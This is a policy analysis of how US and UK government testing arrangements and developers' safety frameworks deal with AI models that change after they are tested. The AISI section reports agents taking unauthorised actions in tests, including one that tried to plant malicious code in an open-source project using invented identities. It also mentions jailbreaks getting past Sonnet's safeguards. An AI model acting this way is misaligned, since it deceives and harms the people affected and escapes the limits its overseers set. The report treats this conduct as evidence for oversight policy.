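The federal government tests frontier models under agreements with individual developers and, since August 2026, under a voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June. The executive order does not require a developer to release the version that the government tested. The agreements and the framework are not public and could contain such a requirement, although nothing officials have announced suggests one.

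| Document | What the public can read | Duty to serve the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | An announcement | None announced |
| Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | An announcement | None announced |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | The full text | None |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | The title, date and length | Unknown |

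### The CAISI agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The institute would receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute would also do research with the companies and, together with its British counterpart, suggest ways to make the models safer. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so even if one of them contained a promise to release the tested version, the government probably could not have enforced it in court.

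On 5 May 2026, CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not announce which terms had changed, or whether the new agreements are more binding than the old memoranda. According to Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, Meta still had no agreement in late June, when the White House urged it to submit its models too.

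By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. NIST confirms that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. CAISI can therefore examine a model more closely than most outsiders can, but it often tests a version that customers won't use.

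Access after release is the most promising part of these agreements for addressing later changes, because it lets CAISI test the served model as well. CAISI needs to know when a model has changed to use that access well, but neither announcement mentions a duty to tell it about changes, to identify the tested weights by a hash, or to keep a copy of them. It is also unclear whether the 2024 wording would cover change (c) in the running example, the post-training that makes a model more capable. A developer that kept the old name could argue that the result was not a "major new model".

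A strict duty to serve the identical model that was tested would fit these agreements badly, because it would forbid repairs to safeguards and NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the agreements' purposes. A suitable clause would have to let the developer make repairs and then let CAISI check them. Such a clause may exist, but the public might not hear about the second test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

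### The text of the executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the text appeared three days later in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the defence of government computers. Section 3 deals with frontier models and gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and related work, and they set a threshold.
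2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency responsible for signals intelligence, decides whether a model reaches the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The director consults other security and technology officials first.
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
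4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day window ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose the government gets a model on 1 September, trusted partners on 1 October, and the public on 1 November. The developer can keep training the model through October, after the government's window has closed, and the order does not require it to stop or to show the government the result. The order also sets no minimum length for the window. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes a commentator who says a leaked draft had allowed 90 days. That would have given testers more time with the model, but their copy would also have had longer to go out of date unless the developer stopped training.

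The order requires terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These mostly protect the developer's model while the government has it, and none of them concerns what the developer serves afterwards. The law firm Ropes & Gray said in June that the parties still had to negotiate the details, so a developer could have accepted further terms.

Section 3(c) makes it harder to require developers to serve only the model version that the government examined. It bars officials from reading section 3 as authorising any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Such a rule would come close to a permit requirement, since every new version would need another examination. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the order could not have created a permit system anyway,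 because it cites no statute that would allow one, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. That seems right about the order, but section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, not any powers that officials have under other laws.

Customers cannot enforce the order either. Section 5 includes a standard clause saying that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government "or any other person". A bank therefore could not sue under the order if it discovered that its supplier had released a different model from the one the NSA examined.

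### CAISI's smaller role

In May, CAISI was the federal government's designated main point of contact for companies that wanted their commercial models tested. The executive order issued a month later does not mention it. The Commerce Department takes part in section 3 through the director of NIST, but only as one of several officials to be consulted. The NSA's director makes the most important decision. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a White House directive to CAISI in June, amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

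This shift could affect what outsiders learn about changed models. Gizmodo notes that CAISI has publicly shared information about the capabilities of models it tests. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, and the order provides only for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order is also narrower than CAISI's agreements, which cover national security risks in general. A model becomes "covered" under the order only through its cyber capabilities, so a version with new skill in biology but none in hacking would not cross the threshold.

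### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework on time. On 3 August, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official had not immediately explained what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The next day, White House staff briefed companies on the framework. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and that uninvited companies did not know what the framework contained.

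*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports one detail from that meeting, that the framework would exempt cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. It would therefore mainly cover hosted models, where it is harder to check which version is running.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

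The most determined attempt to obtain the complete text has been a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit. The group requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August (Protect Democracy, *Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026) and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It complains that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, which companies may release products (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The first response, 132 pages from the White House's science office, disclosed the names of two officials and almost nothing else (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

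On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found that matched a narrower request, even though it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did have to provide an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through that index, which has three parts:

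- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority;
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

The earliest message in the last group dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were already approving lists of users while they were still writing the rules. The index describes the messages as identifying the partners, but does not indicate whether they also identify the version of the model those partners would receive.

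The seven withheld pages are long enough to include a sentence about later versions. The government's reasons for withholding them include national security, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and the confidentiality of advice to the president. It says it cannot separate out any part for release. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those reasons.

### Pressure on developers outside the framework

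The government has other ways to influence a release. On 12 June, within two weeks of the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the public lost all access to the model. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

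*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, collects these events and argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Conner, who listed the open questions in October, also wrote this article. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same view. Ropes & Gray had warned more cautiously that voluntary rules tend to become expected practice once most of an industry follows them.

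If the critics are right, a developer might in practice have to serve something close to what the government examined. The threat of export controls probably deters a company from showing officials one model and then releasing a much more dangerous one. But it is a poor substitute for a rule, because nobody outside the government knows which changes would provoke a response, and officials would first have to notice the change. The published accounts of the GPT-5.6 launch concern who could use the model and when. OpenAI's statement, as the Center for American Progress quotes it, includes no promise to keep the model the same between the preview and the broad launch.

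### Confidential testing and independent assessors

There are good reasons to keep some of this testing secret. A developer that knew the benchmark questions could train its model on them, or tune it to fail them and stay below the threshold. Detailed results could also show attackers which models are worth stealing. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the White House has argued the tests could contain classified information. Developers may also hesitate to hand over a model without safeguards unless the government promises confidentiality.

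The argument for keeping the tests voluntary is mostly about speed and political power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, defended voluntary testing in May, before the order. It endorsed a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers give CAISI any model with "materially new capabilities" a few weeks before release. Congress would not need to pass a law, and no future administration would inherit a compulsory checkpoint that it could use against its enemies. The events of June suggest that keeping the tests voluntary does not prevent that kind of pressure. But the proposal's trigger is sensible for changed models. It depends on a model's new capabilities rather than its name, so it could cover change (c) if developers applied it to updates as well as launches.

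The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts classified testing but objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. With no outside experts involved, nobody could catch a mistake. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with the agencies concerned, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

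The federation acknowledges that adding another assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable. The proposal would make the original finding more reliable. To keep that finding current, the assessors would also need to know about later versions and have the authority to examine them. A research centre could be well suited to this because it could keep a hash of the weights it tested, or a secure copy of them, without revealing either to the developer's competitors.

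The government could keep the tests secret and still publish any rule for changed models. For example, it could announce that a developer must return for another assessment after any post-training that improves its model's hacking skills, without revealing any benchmark questions. It could also publish whether participants must report changes at all. If the framework contains such a rule, customers and other governments would benefit from knowing about it, but an attacker probably would not.

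### The three changes under the federal arrangements

Suppose the developer in the running example joined the framework in March, and the NSA's director found its model just below the threshold for a covered frontier model. CAISI separately tested the model with and without its safeguards. The developer released the version with safeguards in April.

Change (a), the updated misuse filter, would not affect the NSA's finding if the benchmarks measured the model without filters. It could make CAISI's conclusions about the safeguards out of date, since the new filter could be stronger or weaker than the old one. The public documents would not require the developer to tell CAISI about the change, but CAISI could discover it by using its access after release to repeat its attacks.

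Change (b), the lower numerical precision, would probably not prompt a new test here either, because it is unlikely to raise the model's hacking skill above a threshold.

Change (c) is more serious because the new post-training might take the model over the threshold. The order would allow the developer to ask for a new determination but would not require it to. The developer might not realise that it should ask because, as Ropes & Gray points out, developers may be unable to tell in advance whether their models meet classified criteria. To be careful, the developer could ask the NSA after every substantial round of training, but it could also rely on the March result until someone objected.

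The outcome would be no clearer if the director had already designated the model in March as covered, because the order does not explain whether a designation carries over to later versions. If it does, the developer could argue that it had already given the government 30 days of access. If each version counts as a new model, the developer would be expected to offer access again, which would be inconvenient for a company that updates its model every few weeks. The unpublished framework may settle this. A compromise would be to treat the designation as permanent and ask for new access only when capabilities rise.

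### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace these arrangements with a legal duty. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require tests before release. It warns that the present approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluation before deployment for certain models, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which includes security testing of frontier models. The Center for American Progress describes two more recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to govern frontier models and the president's power to restrict them. It wants any such restriction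 to be subject to disclosure and court review.

A duty to test a model before deployment would not by itself cover changes made afterwards. The EU duties that apply only before a model's first release have the same gap. To close it, Congress would have to extend the duty to modified versions, as SB 53 does for its reports, and define a modification more precisely than California did.

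## The UK AI Security Institute's testing agreements

AISI has tested models from many of the same companies as CAISI, and it has just as little control over what those companies serve afterwards. It relies on developers to provide their models, it cannot block a release, and no agreement it has announced requires a developer to serve the version it tested. In September 2026 it lost early access to some of the newest American models. Ministers then negotiated to retain its access, and Parliament is now debating whether to guarantee that access by law.

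### What AISI can require

AISI is a research organisation within a government department. It has no legal power to compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety. If AISI discovered that a served model had become more dangerous than the one it tested, it could warn the developer and ministers, but it could not order the developer to restore the earlier version.

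Developers have often given AISI substantial access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Access at several stages lets testers see how a model changes before release. But Anthropic's statement described past access and does not oblige the company to continue it.

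The government's published memoranda with developers are not much firmer. Its memorandum with OpenAI, signed in July 2025, is voluntary and not legally binding, and provides for OpenAI to share more technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind's partnership with AISI, announced in December 2025, covers joint safety research and gives AISI access to the company's models, data and ideas for that purpose. Neither company announced how long before a release AISI would receive a model, how the parties would identify the version, or whether AISI would hear about later changes. CAISI's 2024 agreements did at least provide for access before and after release.

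### The joint reports of 2024

AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, then published a joint report on each model afterwards. The Sonnet report appeared on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 report appeared on 18 December, about two weeks after o1's release.

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and kept the name for the upgraded model it released in October. The institutes therefore put "October 2024 Release" in the title of their report, and they used the June version as one of the models for comparison. The release month distinguished the two versions but did not identify the exact weights tested, so readers still had to assume that the model the testers received in advance was the one Anthropic later released.

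The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources and might have reached other conclusions with more. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks to get past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases, but they limited this finding to the version of the safeguards they had tested. If Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards the following week, the report would still have been correct about that version but would no longer have described the product.

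### Testing with safeguards switched off

AISI's most discussed tests of 2026 examined models in a different configuration from the one customers use. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran AI agents on cybersecurity tasks 122 times, with internet access allowed and the developers' cyber classifiers disabled so that it could measure the models' full abilities. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

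eWeek identifies the models by product name, and describes the tests by their dates and by the settings that AISI changed. Given Anthropic's promise about model IDs, the name may be enough to identify the weights of Mythos 5, provided that AISI tested the released model rather than a special copy. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" is weaker evidence.

The July tests would stay valid after an update to the misuse filter, but not after new post-training. The same is true of the NSA's benchmarks if those measure models without filters. The July tests are a poor guide to the product itself. An agent went wrong in about 8% of the runs, but that figure should not be expected to hold for customers, because their requests pass through the classifiers and their agents may have no access to the open internet. If a developer advertised its product as "tested by AISI" based on these runs, the claim would apply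 at most to the model's weights.

### The access dispute of September 2026

On 8 July, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament, saying that AISI already received the recent core frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Sources told the Financial Times that the decision worried people in AISI and elsewhere in the government. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and others.

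Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but it shares its weights with Fable 5.1, which the British public could use. AISI had lost the chance to examine those weights before release.

AISI also could not rely on its July results. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's own simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Anthropic cautions that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour, but a difference that large between consecutive versions is still a good reason not to apply a finding about one to the other. The newer model appears to behave better, but AISI had no opportunity to confirm that before release.

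Anthropic's reasons remain unclear. After the July incidents, it had paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring, which could explain the decision. Pressure from Washington may also have played a role, and a report later that month made this more plausible.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026), which recounts Politico's report. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy with every new frontier model.

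If so, the policy had not previously kept AISI from testing models before release, since it could still test them after the Americans. The order of testing matters more when a release is close, because the second tester may get the model too late to influence its safeguards. Once the models were public, AISI could presumably test the served model directly, as any customer can, but without the unprotected versions and internal information that make its work more informative than a customer's.

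Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have broken any agreement by leaving AISI out. If developers can decline to submit a new model, they can also retrain a previously tested model without resubmitting it.

### What access AISI has regained

The government announced on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that ministers had spent several weeks working with the developers and the American government to "retain access" for AISI before release. The talks had included a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations in New York.

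Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the September reports had concerned Anthropic and OpenAI. The statement left unclear whether AISI had since received Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or the new GPT-6 models. It also announced no terms, such as a minimum testing period or a promise to report changes. The day after the statement, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered questions before the Commons committee about how they work with AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

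### The case for and against compulsory testing

Narayan had told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. The September dispute strengthened the case for it, and the committee's November report listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten "critical gaps" in Britain's arrangements. The other gaps included the lack of independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, compulsory incident reporting, and the power to restrict or halt deployment. These would need separate provisions, because a law that let AISI examine a model would not automatically let anyone stop its release.

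A second parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had considered the subject as a matter of individual rights. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), discusses testing by regulators before products reach the market in examining where existing protections fall short. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (2026), the report's 20 recommendations would require both developers and the organisations that use their systems to carry out due diligence.

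Support also came from the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), Blaise Metreweli. In a speech on 5 December, she called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She said such evaluation should become an established requirement, as safety assessment is in aviation and medicine. She contrasted annual worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion with AISI's annual funding of £80 million. Most of the worldwide spending has nothing to do with testing.

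Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the next day. He argued that a British law could do little to restrain the leading developers, because they are in the United States and China. But it could lead them to withhold their products, he said, leaving Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself against the same risks.

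*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) supports this argument with figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The figures show that developers treat countries differently, but they are weak evidence that a testing law would greatly reduce Britain's access to models. Britain's rate was 7% without any such law, and the EU's was only four percentage points higher under far more demanding rules.

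The White House's reported request raises a more serious difficulty. If a British law required an American company to hand over a model while Washington was asking it to wait, the company could not satisfy both governments. Britain's main sanction would be to keep the product off its market, the outcome Reynolds wants to avoid. A statute could strengthen AISI's position in negotiations, but the statute would probably still need an understanding with Washington to work.

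### The cybersecurity bill

The government has meanwhile sought some powers of its own. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services such as energy, health and water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government establish how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would supply the details.

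Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and penalise those that refuse. A developer could fall under the clause as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model.

Reynolds was rejecting a general requirement to test frontier models in December, so his comments are compatible with the amendment if the power is confined to suppliers of essential services. The bill could be more useful than a general requirement for models that change after testing. An inspector who can test a model because a power company depends on it has reason to examine the version the company is using now, regardless of what AISI tested before launch. Much would depend on the secondary legislation, particularly whether it let inspectors act before an incident and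 required suppliers to report changes.

### Whether the proposals cover later changes

British proposals have focused on access before release. None of the committee's ten gaps is specifically about a model that changes after testing, though independent verification of safety claims comes close, since "AISI tested this model" is such a claim. Metreweli's proposal is also tied to commercial release, so if Parliament enacted it as worded, it might not cover change (c), for the same reason that CAISI's 2024 agreements might not. The voluntary system has a similar weakness, because AISI receives "core" frontier models, and a retrained version of an existing product may not qualify as one.

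A statute would also need to define what AISI had tested. eWeek notes that a future requirement could cover the model alone or an agent with its tools, credentials and network access. If the law covered only the model, a developer could connect it to the open internet without a new test, even though internet access helped make the July incidents possible.

Ministers have shown more interest in the technical side of the problem. Narayan told Parliament that managing the risks may increasingly depend on independently verifying claims about how AI systems are developed and operated, and that the government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised more details of this support in the coming months. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also included independent verification in plans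 for an international agreement, which Britain intends to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Verifying a system in operation could include proving that the served model has the weights AISI examined, but the government has not yet proposed to require this.

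## Developers' voluntary commitments and customer contracts

A developer could promise to keep serving the tested model even where no law requires it, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made no such public commitment. They have promised to test major new models, and their safety frameworks call for another assessment when a model becomes much more capable. However, they reserve the right in their customer contracts to change or withdraw a model.

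### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made in July 2023. The companies agreed to adversarially test every major new model, with outside experts taking part, and to publish a report on each significant new release. Neither promise explicitly covers later versions of a model that is already public.

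Both promises cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In its note *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine takes this to mean the next generation of models. The examples in the text, which include GPT-4 and Claude 2, support that reading. If "current" instead means the frontier on the day of release, the promises would not cover a company's retrained second-best model unless it outperformed every rival. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Now that the EU AI Act and SB 53 apply, a company could argue that its promises have expired.

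In one of the eight commitments, the companies agreed to develop watermarks or similar data for AI-generated audio and images, identifying the "service or model" that created them. But a company could satisfy that wording by naming only the service, and the commitment does not cover text.

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced that May, cover more of a model's lifecycle. Signatories agreed to assess risks throughout it, including before deployment, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to publish frameworks explaining how they would do so. A company that retrained a released model and never assessed it again would struggle to claim it had kept the commitment to assess risks throughout the lifecycle. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides when to test, so the effect on a changed model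 depends on the company's framework.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all the models it offers to the public. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

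Anthropic compares a new version with its most capable analysed model, not with the version's predecessor. If it has analysed Mythos 5.1 and then retrains a smaller Claude model to be much better at hacking, its policy would not require a separate analysis as long as the smaller model remains weaker than Mythos 5.1. This is reasonable if both models have the same safeguards and users, because the smaller model then poses no more risk than the stronger one, but less so if Anthropic restricts the stronger model to vetted users and offers the smaller one to everyone.

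Anthropic commits either to keep its safeguard practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. It also promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. In practice, these commitments mostly require disclosure, and the public may learn of a weaker filter months after Anthropic introduces it.

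Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each Risk Report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information that Anthropic has removed. The trust can also request a review. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

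The policy changed five times between February and July 2026. According to Anthropic's log (2026), version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite that introduced the Risk Reports, and version 3.3, in May, "refines" the rule on separate analyses of individual models. The log also records that in 2024, after finishing a round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. The board must approve each revision. Anthropic publishes each one by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can at least tell which commitments applied on a given date.

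### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any "new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, if OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address the risks at that threshold. Each kind of risk has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and one at "Critical" could create an unprecedented danger. The framework can apply to a significant new feature, the release of weights, or an incremental update with an "unexpectedly significant" gain in capability.

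That last example is somewhat circular, because OpenAI may need to test an update to discover that the gain was unexpectedly large. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The group also recommends whether to release a covered model, and senior management makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The 2025 framework has no higher threshold, so a later version of Astra could become better at hacking without crossing another threshold. OpenAI would then have to reassess that version only if the existing report on Astra's safeguards no longer applied.

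OpenAI had already decided that the framework was out of date. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the rewrite in August, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) added that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. If OpenAI adopts that rule and applies it to released models, it would cover much of the retraining in change (c), whatever the resulting model was called. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to the public.

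On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties. The document is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice. It repeats the Code's main rule on when to update a Model Report, but applies it only to models subject to the EU AI Act. It has no explicit test for a "substantially modified" model, although SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they identify one.

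OpenAI's wording on six-monthly updates is also looser than the Code's. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The Code also counts changes in a model's tendencies and surroundings, and the changes need not be material. A model that had become more deceptive but no more capable would therefore need an update under the Code but not under OpenAI's wording. OpenAI has signed the Code, so the AI Office can hold it to the stricter version.

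### The three changes under company frameworks

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the most direct rule on later versions. After the risk assessment for a model's first external release, the company assesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Because this rule compares the new version with an earlier version of the same model, it fits change (c), the post-training that raises capability, better than Anthropic's rule does. As with the other frameworks, the company decides what counts as "meaningful" or "material".

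| Change | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Updated misuse filter | Report a noteworthy change, generally in the next Risk Report | Reassess if the change is significant and the safeguards report no longer reasonably applies |
| (b) Lower numerical precision | No separate analysis | Ordinarily no new safety measures if the original model was below "High" |
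| (c) Post-training that raises capability | Separate analysis only if the result is significantly more capable than every model already analysed | Reassess if the result might reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address |

OpenAI is unusual in mentioning change (b). A footnote covers models that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or quantises from one that fell below the "High" threshold. It does not exempt compressed copies of a more dangerous model such as Astra, but the existing safeguards report would probably still cover them. None of these rules would require OpenAI to check whether lower precision had weakened the model's refusals.

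OpenAI may also make change (a) by reducing its own safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the decision and remain more protective than the rival.

### When a broken promise is deception

California can enforce the framework that a large developer publishes under SB 53, but a company's best-known safety policy may not be that framework. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* for that purpose. Challenging a broken promise in either company's older policy might therefore require a more general law against deception.

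In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and was important enough to affect their choices, but it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Statements of fact are the easiest to judge. If a developer makes change (c) and then advertises that government experts tested "this model", the FTC could compare the advertisement with the training records. Anthropic makes a similarly precise statement directly to customers when it guarantees that the weights behind a model ID never change.

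Promises about future conduct are harder to enforce, because a company may honestly change its mind. In privacy cases, the FTC has limited companies' freedom to go back on such promises. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, an educational publisher that rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it collected under the old ones. By analogy, a developer that sold annual subscriptions by promising to retest every update could not safely drop the promise halfway through the year without telling subscribers.

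Safety frameworks rarely make definite promises to customers. Anthropic describes its policy as a living document and some of its goals as "not hard commitments", while OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests on updated models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The criticism may be fair, but the FTC would still need to show that the old wording had misled customers.

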